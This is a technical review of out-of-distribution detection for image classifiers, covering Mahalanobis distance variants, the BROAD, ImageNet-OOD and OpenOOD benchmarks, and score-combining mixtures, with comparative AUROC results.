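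Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) offer another explanation in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. Most feature directions may carry no information about the new class, but the distance sums over all of them. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its last hidden layer. If these are independent and normally distributed, the squared distances of ordinary images have a standard deviation of 64. A new class that lies eight standard deviations from the mean in a single direction adds only 64 to the squared distance, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

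Their fix, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts from the plain distance the distance to one Gaussian fitted to all the training images regardless of class. Uninformative directions contribute about equally to both distances and cancel out. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the new ones, the AUROC rose from 74.9% to 81.0%, slightly above MSP at 80.1%. In a simulation where all classes shared one covariance matrix, the plain distance reached 83% and the relative distance 100%. Using one covariance matrix for classes with different shapes therefore can't be the only cause of the plain distance's errors.

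### Mahalanobis scores on newer networks

The 2021 result on new classes does not hold for every network. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) compared Mahalanobis and MSP on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. On a fine-tuned vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, Mahalanobis scored 95.5% and MSP 91.9%. On a small ResNet, the two were about level, at 81.7% and 81.2%.

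Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested 44 ImageNet networks on five OOD datasets. At a 5% false alarm rate, plain Mahalanobis distance missed an average of 42.5% of the OOD images, the rescaled version (Mahalanobis++) missed 34.9%, and MSP missed 52.7%. Results varied widely, even between networks with the same architecture. On one ResNet-50, plain Mahalanobis missed 49.5% and MSP missed 72.0%. On another ResNet-50, trained with a different objective, plain Mahalanobis missed 95.5% and MSP missed 54.0%.

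Müller and Hein also measured how much the spread of each class differs from the shared spread. The difference was 0.05 for a vision transformer on which Mahalanobis worked well and 0.26 for SwinV2, a transformer on which it worked badly. Rescaling cut SwinV2's figure to 0.12, and its miss rate on one set of new classes fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. This fits the explanation from 2021 but doesn't test it in isolation, because rescaling also removes the effect of feature length. On SwinV2, images with short feature vectors got low distances whether they were normal or not.

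Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, also conclude that the method is "not universally reliable" and that its performance depends on how a network was pre-trained and fine-tuned. The averages that *MahaVar* reports for a ResNet-50 and two transformers still show the older pattern. On two sets of new classes close to ImageNet's, plain Mahalanobis averaged 71.2% AUROC and MSP 74.8%. On three sets further from ImageNet, Mahalanobis averaged 86.2% and MSP 84.7%. Mahalanobis++ beat both, with 78.5% on the close sets and 93.9% on the distant ones.

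These figures are not directly comparable with those of Techapanurak and Okatani, who summed distances from several layers. Most later work uses only the last hidden layer. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) finds that the best layer varies considerably with the domain and the definition of OOD, so an equal-weight sum may have weakened the signal from a good layer by including poor ones.

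A detector that does better on new classes may still miss a broken sensor. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with simple synthetic images, such as noise and solid colours, and counted a test as failed if the detector missed at least 10% of the images. Plain Mahalanobis failed 10 of the tests on SwinV2 and 14 on another transformer, while the rescaled version failed none. Such images often produce short feature vectors, which plain Mahalanobis scores as normal. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for recordings of brain activity. Mahalanobis distance beat scores based on the network's predictions when the channels were shuffled or the sampling rate changed, but it did worse than chance when a filter removed the slow waves.

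## Seventeen detection scores on five kinds of shift: the BROAD benchmark

Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, ran a wider test on larger networks. They compared 17 detection scores, most of them designed to find novel classes, on their benchmark BROAD, which covers five kinds of shift. No score did well on all five. The team concluded that detectors reliably catch only the kinds of shift they were designed to catch. Many of their results on generated images and on pictures of several objects fit this conclusion. But on one of their two networks, all 17 scores were better at catching corrupted images than novel classes.

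### The datasets and the scores

The normal images are photographs from the validation set of ImageNet. The OOD images come from twelve datasets in five groups:

- Novel classes: plants from the nature site iNaturalist, varied pictures from the photo site Flickr (OpenImage-O), and pictures that a ResNet-50 had confidently misclassified (ImageNet-O).
- Corruptions: ImageNet photographs with blur, grain, snow or raised brightness, each at the highest of five severities.
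- Generated images: 25 pictures per ImageNet class from BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, and 25 per class from Stable Diffusion, which draws pictures from a written description.
- Several objects: CoComageNet, a set of 2,000 photographs that each show at least two ImageNet classes.
- Adversarial inputs: two datasets of images altered to fool a classifier.

The team used a ResNet-50, which classifies 74.2% of normal images correctly, and a vision transformer, which gets 85.3% right.

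The 17 scores include MSP, energy, ODIN, ViM and GradNorm. Mahalanobis distance appears in three versions, which use the first block of layers, the last layer, and an equal-weight average over all layers. Among the newer scores, DICE computes the energy after removing the less important weights of the final layer, and SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class.

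Guille-Escuret and colleagues did no tuning on OOD images. They kept ODIN's default settings, although they note that other researchers had originally chosen those settings using novel classes.

The table gives the AUROC in per cent for seven of the scores, averaged over the datasets in each group. The first figure in each cell is for the transformer and the second for ResNet-50.

| Score | Novel classes | Corruptions | Generated | Several objects | Adversarial |
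|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.6 / 67.3 | 78.6 / 86.7 | 64.8 / 55.6 | 71.9 / 67.5 | 58.5 / 61.2 |
| Energy | 95.5 / 73.8 | 83.8 / 91.1 | 65.9 / 57.7 | 71.3 / 61.6 | 59.7 / 59.6 |
| ViM | 95.8 / 81.6 | 79.8 / 87.0 | 61.0 / 53.3 | 68.5 / 49.0 | 56.9 / 62.9 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4 / 72.3 | 83.3 / 75.2 | 69.0 / 55.4 | 63.4 / 38.9 | 74.8 / 68.9 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2 / 72.7 | 95.6 / 89.4 | 72.5 / 60.9 | 26.1 / 30.0 | 85.6 / 71.5 |
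| DICE | 55.7 / 74.5 | 86.7 / 91.4 | 77.8 / 59.4 | 61.2 / 60.0 | 78.3 / 58.8 |
| SHE | 91.0 / 76.7 | 82.4 / 89.8 | 67.2 / 63.9 | 60.9 / 60.9 | 72.2 / 68.4 |

ViM is a specialised detector, and *ViM* tests it on all three of BROAD's novelty datasets. On the transformer, its novelty score is nearly the highest, but it falls to 61.0% on generated images. Averaging the Mahalanobis distance over all layers, instead of using only the last, lowers the score by eight points on novel classes and raises it by twelve on corruptions, probably because earlier layers retain more of the picture's grain and colour.

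But an early layer alone does not reliably detect corruption. The distance measured at the first block separated snowy images from normal ones with an AUROC of 88.7% on ResNet-50, but only 7.0% on the transformer, where snowy images almost always scored as more normal than the normal ones. The transformer version used only the class token, a summary vector that probably contains little information about the image at that stage.

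The ranking of the scores also depends on the network. The last-layer Mahalanobis distance had the highest average of the 17 on the transformer and the third lowest on ResNet-50.

### Why ResNet-50's scores did better on corruption

On ResNet-50, the energy score reached 91.1% on corruptions but only 73.8% on novel classes, the task it was designed for. All the other scores also did better on corruptions. On the transformer, 14 of the 17 scores did better on novel classes. So a detector's intended use can't fully explain what it catches, and two features of the datasets help explain the rest.

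One is ImageNet-O, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built from a larger ImageNet collection for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They removed the 1,000 classes that standard classifiers learn, kept the pictures that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence, and picked 2,000 clear ones by hand. A score based on confidence should do badly on these pictures, especially when the classifier is another ResNet-50. Energy got 90.6% on iNaturalist and 89.0% on OpenImage-O, but 41.8% on ImageNet-O.

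The same selection favors scores that don't depend on confidence. On ResNet-50, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance got 84.5% on ImageNet-O and only 63.2% on iNaturalist. If Hendrycks and colleagues had selected pictures with small distances, the ImageNet-O result might well have been the lower of the two.

Labelling errors play a smaller part. In a hand check of 400 pictures from each dataset, *In or Out?* found known classes in 20.2% of those from ImageNet-O, 4.9% from OpenImage-O and 2.5% from iNaturalist. If a fifth of the "novel" pictures are really normal, an otherwise perfect detector would still get an AUROC of about 90%, far above 41.8%.

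Without ImageNet-O, energy's average on novel classes rises to 89.8%, just below its 91.1% on corruptions. Thirteen of the 17 scores still do better on corruptions, but eight of those by about two points or less. Detection on ImageNet-O was much better with the transformer, where energy got 90.6%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the dataset becomes trivial for models trained on the larger ImageNet collection, and Guille-Escuret and colleagues don't report how their transformer was pre-trained.

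The other feature is the severity of the corruptions. At the highest severity, ResNet-50 classified only 5.7% of grainy images correctly. The next table compares each network's accuracy with the AUROC of its energy score, both as percentages.

| Images | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 energy | Transformer accuracy | Transformer energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain | 5.7 | 97.9 | 42.9 | 91.2 |
| Blur | 15.0 | 96.6 | 42.1 | 94.5 |
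| Snow | 15.6 | 94.3 | 56.8 | 83.5 |
| Stable Diffusion | 47.4 | 73.1 | 55.8 | 77.0 |
| Brightness | 55.6 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 66.1 |
| BigGAN | 88.6 | 42.4 | 86.3 | 54.8 |

The energy score detects a shift roughly to the extent that the shift disrupts the classifier, because a picture the network can no longer recognise usually produces weak logits, and weak logits mean high energy. This also explains the difference between the networks. The transformer still classified 54% of the corrupted images correctly on average, compared with 23% for ResNet-50, so corruption changed its logits less. Neither network's result on corruptions is likely to apply to light fog, which BROAD doesn't include.

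ResNet-50 classified BigGAN's pictures more accurately than real photographs, and they also looked more normal by its energy score. BigGAN was trained on ImageNet, so it may produce especially typical examples of each class. Twelve of the 17 detection scores were below 50% on these pictures. Guille-Escuret and colleagues say that many methods clearly beat chance on generated images regardless of the generator, but on ResNet-50 only a few did.

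Detectors can catch some generated images. On the transformer, DICE scored 86.3% on BigGAN's pictures, although it was close to chance on novel classes. The Stable Diffusion pictures are harder to interpret because the prompt contained only a class name. The word "crane", for example, could produce either a bird or a machine, so some pictures may show a different class from their label, or none of the known classes.

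The all-layer Mahalanobis distance depends less on the classifier's accuracy. Raised brightness lowered the transformer's accuracy by only nine points, but this score still reached 86.3% on those images, 20 points more than the energy score. That is an advantage only if a monitor should flag bright pictures that the classifier gets right. BROAD's novel classes also differ in picture style, so separating the effects of novelty and style requires other datasets.

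### Several known objects in one picture

BROAD introduced CoComageNet. Guille-Escuret and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for dangerous objects and receives a picture of a knife and a hat. Both classes are familiar, but no single label covers the picture. If the system can output only one label and outputs "hat", the picture passes as safe.

They started from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with every object outlined and labeled, and found 17 of its classes that also exist in ImageNet, such as zebra, banana, pizza and laptop. They took the photographs containing at least two of these classes and kept the 2,000 in which the second-largest class fills the largest share of the picture. For the normal images, they used only ImageNet pictures of the same 17 classes.

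COCO photographs also differ from ImageNet's in angle, distance and lighting. To check whether these differences explain the results, the team built a twin dataset, CoComageNet-mono, from 2,000 other COCO photographs that each contain just one of the classes. With the transformer, MSP scored 71.9% on photographs with several objects and 53.2% on the twin. With ResNet-50, it scored 67.5% and 53.3%. The second object clearly matters most for MSP, but it matters less for some distance scores. The first-block Mahalanobis distance on the transformer scored 63.4% on photographs with several objects and 61.4% on the twin.

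The match between the two collections has at least one mistake, since ImageNet's "kite" is a bird of prey and COCO's is a toy. This affects at most about 8% of the twin and should make it slightly easier to detect, so it doesn't undermine the comparison.

MSP does relatively well because two objects in a picture split the probability between them. Energy should rate a picture with two large logits as more normal, but on the transformer it scored almost as well as MSP. The second object must therefore also lower the largest logit, which reached 71.6% when used alone as the detection score.

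The all-layer Mahalanobis distance scored 26.1% on the transformer, ranking the pictures the wrong way round. It scored 46.7% on the matching set without the additional object, so most of the reversal comes from that object.

Nobody has tested why. One possible reason is short feature vectors, which made the distance unreliable in Müller and Hein's tests. Two objects in an image could shorten its vector if their features point in different directions, since the average of two perpendicular vectors of length 10 has a length of only 7.1. Müller and Hein's finding concerns the last layer, so it might explain the result on ResNet-50, where the last-layer distance scored 38.9%. On the transformer, the last-layer distance scored 63.4%, so the reversal there must come from earlier layers.

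Whether these pictures should count as OOD is also debatable. *In or Out?* defines an OOD image as one that contains none of the known classes, even in the background. By that definition, a picture of a banana beside a laptop is in-distribution, and a detector that accepts it has made no mistake. An engineer whose system acts on a single answer may still want the detector to flag it. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem within a single object, where standard scores can miss an unknown object made of familiar parts.

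### Fitting a mixture to several scores

Since different scores catch different shifts, Guille-Escuret and colleagues combined them. They treat an image's scores as a short vector s, with up to eight entries, and learn how such vectors are distributed for normal images. Their model is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped clouds:

p(s) = Σₖ πₖ N(s; μₖ, Σₖ)

Here πₖ is the weight of cloud k, μₖ is its centre and Σₖ is its covariance matrix, which describes the cloud's width and tilt. The detector flags an image when log p(s) is low, which means normal images rarely produce that combination of scores.

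The combination can be unusual even if every score in it is ordinary. Suppose there are two scores, each scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on normal images, with high values meaning strange and a correlation of 0.9 between them. With a single cloud, a low density is the same as a large value of

Q = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

where a and b are the two scores, and a threshold of 5.99 gives 5% false alarms. An image with scores (1.5, 1.5) has Q = 2.4 and passes. An image with scores (1.5, −1.5) has Q = 45 and triggers the alarm, because on normal images the two scores almost never disagree that much. A detector using either score alone at a 5% false alarm rate would need a value above 1.64 and would miss it.

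The mixture can also flag images whose scores are suspiciously good. For example, scores of (−3, −3) give Q = 9.5, which is above the threshold. This could help when a shift reverses a score's ranking, as several objects do for the all-layer distance, but some false alarms will be unusually clear normal images.

Other ways of combining scores rule this out. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (Novello, Prudent and colleagues, 2024) requires that raising a score never turns an alarm off. A rule that meets this requirement can't flag (1.5, −1.5) without also flagging (1.5, 1.5), which is ordinary.

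Guille-Escuret and colleagues built the mixture as follows.

1. Measure how the scores correlate on normal images, and avoid using several that carry nearly the same information. Among similar scores, prefer the one that best detects the classifier's mistakes on normal images.
2. Compute the chosen scores for 45,000 held-out normal images, and discard the images that the classifier gets wrong, since these often have odd scores.
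3. Fit mixtures of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 clouds, and keep the one that best detects mistakes on normal images. Ten clouds did best on both networks.

The number of clouds made little difference. On the transformer, the average was 82.9% with one cloud and 83.7% with ten. On ResNet-50, it was 71.9% with one and 73.5% with ten.

No step uses OOD images, so BROAD's mixture can't learn to recognise particular OOD datasets. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, found that combined detectors fitted to examples of OOD images mostly learned to do this. A linear rule on the features of ImageNet networks had an average AUROC of 98.9% on new images from an OOD dataset it was fitted to, and 91.7% on one it wasn't fitted to. For CIFAR-100, the figure fell from 94.5% to 74.7%. BROAD's mixture still depends on scores that researchers developed mainly for novel classes.

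### What the mixture gains and costs

The full mixture uses eight scores, with a slightly different set for each network. A fast version uses five that take little compute: MSP, the largest logit, energy, and the last-layer and all-layer Mahalanobis distances. The table gives the average AUROC over the five groups, in per cent, and the computing time as a multiple of the time needed to run the classifier alone.

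| Detector | Transformer AUROC | ResNet-50 AUROC | Transformer time | ResNet-50 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 77.6 | 62.2 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| SHE | 74.7 | 71.9 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Full mixture | 84.4 | 73.9 | 11.53 | 10.92 |
| Fast mixture | 82.7 | 72.3 | 1.25 | 1.19 |

On the transformer, the full mixture beat the best individual score by almost seven points. It also performed more evenly across groups: its lowest result was 73.3%, on the group with several objects, whereas each individual score fell to about 65% or lower on at least one group.

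On ResNet-50, the mixture beats the best single score by 1.94 points, rather than the 4.04 stated in the paper's text. The results table lists SHE at 71.93% and the mixture at 73.87%. The mixture's lead over ReAct, a score that clips unusually large features, is 4.04 points. ReAct would be the best single score without SHE and ASH, another recent method, so the sentence in the text may date from before the team added them.

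Much of the remaining gain on ResNet-50 comes from adversarial inputs. Without them, the mixture would lead SHE by only 0.7 points, and its lowest result, 60.8%, is no better than SHE's. On the transformer, the mixture would still lead the best single score, GradNorm, by 5.5 points.

The full mixture is slow because some of its scores need gradients or several altered copies of each image. An eleven-fold increase in computing time may be too much for a camera that must respond quickly. The fast version keeps most of the gain on the transformer for 25% more computing time. On ResNet-50, it beats SHE by only 0.3 points, and SHE adds almost no computing time.

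### Counting only the classifier's mistakes

In all these results, every shifted image counts as one that the monitor should flag. For corruptions and adversarial inputs, Guille-Escuret and colleagues ran a second test comparing shifted images that the classifier gets wrong with normal images that it gets right. They report that the ranking of the scores was "remarkably consistent" between the two tests, and suggest that a designer may not have to choose between detecting shifts and detecting the errors they cause.

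Their tables support this only in part. The all-layer Mahalanobis distance was the best single score for the transformer's corrupted images in both tests. But MSP moved from 15th place in one test to 4th in the other, and DICE from 2nd to 14th. The rank correlation between the two tests (1 would mean identical orderings) is about 0.44 for the transformer's corrupted images and 0.67 for ResNet-50's. Other studies of failure detection have also found that the ranking depends on the test.

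MSP's AUROC rose from 78.6% in the first test to 95.8% in the second because the second leaves out corrupted images that the transformer classified correctly and normal images that it got wrong. The transformer classified more than half of the corrupted images correctly, presumably often with high confidence. In the first test, MSP's AUROC falls when these images look normal.

The fast mixture had the best average in the error test, which also included mistakes on normal images. It scored 91.0% on the transformer and 86.1% on ResNet-50, where the best single score was half a point behind. For mistakes on normal images alone, MSP did better than the mixture, with 89.2% against 85.8% on the transformer and 86.3% against 79.2% on ResNet-50. A system that mostly receives normal images could therefore catch fewer of its mistakes if it used the mixture instead of MSP.

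## New classes against changed style and image quality: ImageNet-OOD and OpenOOD

Most novelty datasets, including BROAD's, change the style of the pictures as well as the class. *COOkeD* (2025), which proposes a detector built from several classifiers, notes that the change in style makes the benchmark datasets furthest from the training classes easier to detect.

There are two ways to separate novelty from style. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) collected new classes whose pictures look like the training data. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) kept the new classes unchanged and added known classes in unfamiliar styles to the normal images. Detectors did much worse on both tests than on the usual ones, and many rated a familiar object in a new style as stranger than a new object.

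### Choosing new classes that look like ImageNet

The 1,000 standard ImageNet classes come from ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes arranged in a tree of word meanings called WordNet. The same process collected the images for all of them, so classes outside the standard 1,000 should show new objects in a familiar kind of photograph. But many of these classes aren't really new. For example, ImageNet-O, one of BROAD's three novelty datasets, contains "pastry dough", although "dough" is a standard class.

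Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky narrowed the collection down as follows.

1. They removed the 1,000 known classes and every class above or below them in the tree. "Frozen dessert" had to go because its pictures can show ice cream, which is a known class.
2. They removed all living things, because the tree mixes biological and everyday categories. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but the tree doesn't connect the two.
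3. They removed classes that a classifier could reasonably treat as variants of a known one. A network trained to tell dogs from vehicles may have learned to tell animals from vehicles, and then a cat is arguably just an unusual example of the first class. So they moved each known class as far up the tree as it could go without merging with another, and counted everything below that point as known.
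4. They looked at the remaining classes by hand and dropped those that people can't reliably distinguish from a known class in a photograph, such as violas and violins.

Checking all 5,074 remaining candidates against all 1,000 known classes would have taken about five million comparisons. The team considered only classes that share a direct parent with a known class, as a coffee maker does with a microwave, which left 13,831 pairs. They spent 20 hours choosing classes and another six removing mislabelled pictures. The resulting dataset, also called ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images from 637 classes.

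ImageNet-OOD excludes living things, but animals make up a large part of ImageNet's standard classes. The new classes therefore still differ from the known ones in subject matter, and the dataset doesn't test how a detector would handle a new breed of dog.

### Nine detectors on thirteen networks

The team tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The detectors were MSP, energy, the largest logit, Mahalanobis distance, ViM, ReAct, KNN, Max-Cosine and ASH-B. KNN measures the distance from an image's features to those of its nearest training images. Max-Cosine uses the largest cosine between the feature vector and the final layer's class weights. Unlike Techapanurak and Okatani's cosine detector, it needs no retraining. ASH-B sets the smaller features to zero, sets the rest to a single shared value, and then computes the energy.

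The next table gives the AUROC in per cent, averaged over the 13 networks. OpenImage-O is the older novelty dataset from Flickr. The normal images are ordinary ImageNet photographs in the first two columns and images of known classes with a changed appearance in the last three. A pure novelty detector should rate these changed images as more normal than ImageNet-OOD's new classes.

| Detector | OpenImage-O against ImageNet | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet | ImageNet-OOD against restyled images | ImageNet-OOD against sketches | ImageNet-OOD against corrupted images |
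|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 | 46.4 | 55.5 |
| Largest logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 | 41.0 | 52.3 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 | 39.9 | 51.5 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 | 38.0 | 55.4 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 | 31.8 | 46.4 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 35.0 | 36.9 | 41.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 43.6 |
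| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 | 26.3 | 39.7 |

ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trails it by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD. ViM leads MSP by 4.3 points on OpenImage-O and has no lead on ImageNet-OOD. Max-Cosine has the largest gain over MSP on the clean dataset, ImageNet-OOD, at 0.9 points.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky looked for the source of the leads on OpenImage-O by examining the images on which the detectors disagreed most with MSP. ViM tended to flag pictures that resemble textures, and ASH-B tended to flag pictures that contain or resemble text. OpenImage-O appears to have more such pictures than ImageNet-OOD, so a detector that flags them will score well there whether or not the objects in them are new.

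The averages are less reliable for judging individual detectors. The team took each detector's settings from its inventors' ImageNet experiments, and those settings may suit some of the 13 networks badly. ReAct's 63.4% looks especially doubtful. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports that, on a single ResNet-50, ReAct did slightly better than MSP on both of the harder novelty datasets it used.

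The same results support the main finding about ViM. Its lead over MSP was 15.5 points on textures, 5.6 on OpenImage-O and 1.2 on plants. It trailed MSP by 1.3 points on NINCO, a hand-checked set of new classes, and by 6.6 on SSB-hard, the only one of the five datasets whose classes come from ImageNet-21K. So ViM's advantage was largest where the pictures looked least like ImageNet, and it disappeared when they came from the same collection.

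Even the small gains on ImageNet-OOD may not come from better recognition of new objects. On a ResNet-50, the team split the normal images into those that the classifier gets right and those that it gets wrong:

| Detector | Correct normal images against new classes | Misclassified normal images against new classes |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9 | 54.7 |
| Largest logit | 86.3 | 61.8 |
| Energy | 85.4 | 62.4 |

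The overall AUROC is the average of the two columns, weighted by the classifier's accuracy. At an accuracy of 76%, switching from MSP to the largest logit lowers the overall AUROC by about 0.5 points through the correctly classified images and raises it by about 1.7 through the misclassified ones. The net gain of 1.2 points therefore comes from accepting more of the classifier's mistakes. This helps in a test of novelty, where a misclassified dog still belongs to a known class, but it would make a monitor meant to stop mistakes worse.

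### Known objects in a new style

The restyled images come from ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 pictures of 200 known classes as paintings, cartoons, toys, embroidery and tattoos. MSP had an AUROC of 48.0% and ViM 35.9% at separating ImageNet-OOD's new classes from these images. This means ViM gave a random ImageNet-R image a higher novelty score than a random photograph of a new class about 64% of the time. All nine detectors were below 50% on ImageNet-R and on the sketches, but five were slightly above 50% on the corrupted images.

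One possible explanation is that a tattoo of a dog is simply further from the training data than a photograph of a coffee maker. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky checked this with a separate network, trained without labels on a different collection of photographs. They used its features to measure how far each picture was from the most similar ImageNet picture, and divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by this distance. For every group they computed the AUROC against normal ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50, and then fitted a straight line to each dataset:

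AUROC = α + β · distance

For the energy score, the 95% confidence interval for α was 0.850 to 0.874 on the restyled images and 0.755 to 0.779 on the new classes. The intervals didn't overlap for ViM or ReAct either, but they did for MSP. The difference in α is the difference between the datasets at zero distance, and it applies at other distances only if the two slopes are similar. In the plotted groups, restyled images were also easier to detect than new classes at similar distances, so distance alone, at least as this network measures it, doesn't explain the result.

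A single photograph of an ostrich shows the effect more directly. The ResNet-50 classified the original correctly with almost 100% confidence. MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all rated it as more normal than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. The team then zoomed in on the ostrich. The classifier still gave the right answer, with 98% confidence, but the scores changed:

| Detector | Share of new-class images that look stranger than the zoomed ostrich |
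|---|---|
| MSP | 95.3% |
| Energy | 83.7% |
| ViM | 61.6% |
| ReAct | 61.4% |

If we set each detector's threshold to flag 75% of new-class images, MSP and energy would still accept the zoomed ostrich, but ViM and ReAct would reject it, even though zooming changed neither its class nor the classifier's prediction.

The identity from the first section, log MSP(x) = E(x) + maxₖ zₖ, explains how the energy can change when the confidence hardly does. The zoomed picture has an MSP of 0.98, and log 0.98 is only −0.02, so its energy is almost exactly minus its largest logit. The zoom must have lowered that logit while leaving it far above the others, which raised the energy but barely changed the MSP. ViM and ReAct also build on the energy, so they would share this sensitivity. The team chose the ostrich as an illustration, and it can't show how often a zoom has this effect.

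### The test on untrained networks

The team also ran seven of the detectors on networks with random weights. These networks have not been trained on any data, so no images are in-distribution for them, and a detector should not score one group of images as more normal than another. The team argues that a well-behaved detector should therefore have an AUROC of about 50% on every dataset.

The tests used five ResNet-50s with different random weights on ImageNet-OOD, ImageNet-R, and blurred and noisy photographs at the highest severity. AUROCs for the new classes in ImageNet-OOD were close to 50%, as expected. But the detectors ranked blurred images as less normal than clean ones, with AUROCs above 50%, and noisy images as more normal. They also tended to rank the restyled images in ImageNet-R as more normal. Results were similar for two other kinds of convolutional network, except for ViM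 on one of them.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky don't explain the direction of these results, but the cause is probably the size of the network's response. Blur removes fine detail, which weakens the filters' response, while noise adds detail and strengthens it. Neither effect requires the network to have learned anything about objects. Suppose a clean picture gives an untrained two-class network the logits (2, 0), with an MSP of 0.88 and an energy of −2.1. If blur halves the response, the logits become (1, 0), the MSP falls to 0.73 and the energy rises to −1.3, so both detectors rate the picture as stranger. If noise doubles the response, the logits become (4, 0) and the MSP rises to 0.98.

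The test shows that a detector can separate images by their quality alone. It is weaker evidence about trained networks, where the direction of the effect can change. In BROAD, the energy score of a trained ResNet-50 flagged grainy photographs almost perfectly. Training evidently replaces the simple link between fine detail and a strong response, and we can't learn what replaces it by testing a random network.

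### Full-spectrum detection

Yang, Zhou and Liu had already defined a version of the task, full-spectrum detection, in which the detector has to accept both ordinary and covariate-shifted images of known classes and reject only new classes. They argue that the main aim of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training data, and that treating a known object in a new style as OOD contradicts this aim.

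The simplest benchmark uses a small network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. A detector should accept MNIST digits, digits from a postal service, and photographs of house numbers. The new classes most like MNIST are letters (notMNIST) and pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), and the others are textures and photographs.

They first showed that the classic version of this test, without the extra digits, is a poor measure of novelty detection. For each picture, they took the mean and standard deviation of every channel in the network's first layer. These numbers reflect brightness, contrast and texture, but contain almost no information about which character the picture shows. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to the numbers from normal digits and flagged any picture with a low density. This style score had an AUROC of 99.8% on letters, compared with 88.8% for MSP, and at least 99.9%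 on every other dataset. MNIST may be an extreme case, since white strokes on a black background have a very distinctive style, and they don't report the same test for photographs.

When the postal digits and house numbers counted as normal, MSP's AUROC fell from 88.8% to 32.5% on letters and from 99.4% to 39.7% on clothing. MSP usually rated the new classes as more normal than the known ones, because most of the known digits in this test didn't look like MNIST.

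The team's own detector, SEM, tries to subtract style from the score. Let x be the network's last-layer features and xₙ the first-layer style numbers. If the features combine style with independent information about the object, then p(x) = p(xₛ) p(xₙ), where xₛ is the part that describes the object. Taking logarithms gives the score:

SEM(x) = log p(xₛ) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

A low SEM indicates a new class. For example, a house number might have log p(x) = −10 because of its odd background, but its style is also rare, with log p(xₙ) = −8, so its SEM is −2. A letter drawn like an MNIST digit might have the same log p(x) but an ordinary style, with log p(xₙ) = −1, so its SEM is −9 and the detector flags it. A detector that used only p(x) couldn't tell the two apart.

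After a short round of extra training that made the style numbers more distinctive, SEM reached 96.7% on letters in the full-spectrum test. The gain was much smaller on a benchmark based on CIFAR-10 photographs, where SEM averaged 75.7% on the most similar new classes and MSP 71.6%. Removing style made detection worse on textures in the classic MNIST test, where SEM scored only 77.3% and MSP 99.3%, because textures differ from digits largely in style. The assumption that style and object are independent is also only approximately true, since some objects appear mostly in certain kinds of picture.

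### OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues applied the full-spectrum test to ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5, which covers nearly 40 methods. Their normal images are 45,000 ImageNet photographs plus three shifted sets: all of ImageNet-R; 10,000 corrupted photographs spread evenly over 15 corruptions and five severities; and ImageNet-V2, a later test set meant to replicate how the original was collected. The new classes are the same as in OpenOOD's standard test, so the two results are comparable.

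Some earlier researchers had chosen their detectors' settings on the test images themselves. For this benchmark, Zhang and colleagues set aside separate images for tuning, and the new classes in them don't appear in the test. For ImageNet, the tuning set has 5,000 normal photographs and 1,763 pictures from OpenImage-O. This prevents a detector from learning the test classes in advance, but the settings can still adapt to the style of OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the test datasets. The developers also tune every detector for new classes, even when they later test it on changed styles.

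In the standard test, no method was best everywhere. On the new classes closest to CIFAR-10, KNN scored highest among the detectors that need no retraining, with 90.6%, while ASH scored 75.3%. On the corresponding ImageNet test, ASH led with 78.2% and KNN scored 71.1%. This may be partly because researchers developed the methods on different benchmarks.

The full-spectrum test lowered the AUROC of most methods by more than ten points on the new classes closest to ImageNet. MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, a training method that arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%, which put it ahead of MSP although it had been behind in the standard test. Training on artificially altered photographs also helped. One such method, AugMix, raised the SHE detector's AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best full-spectrum result on these classes. Zhang and colleagues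 found no clear benefit on the more distant new classes.

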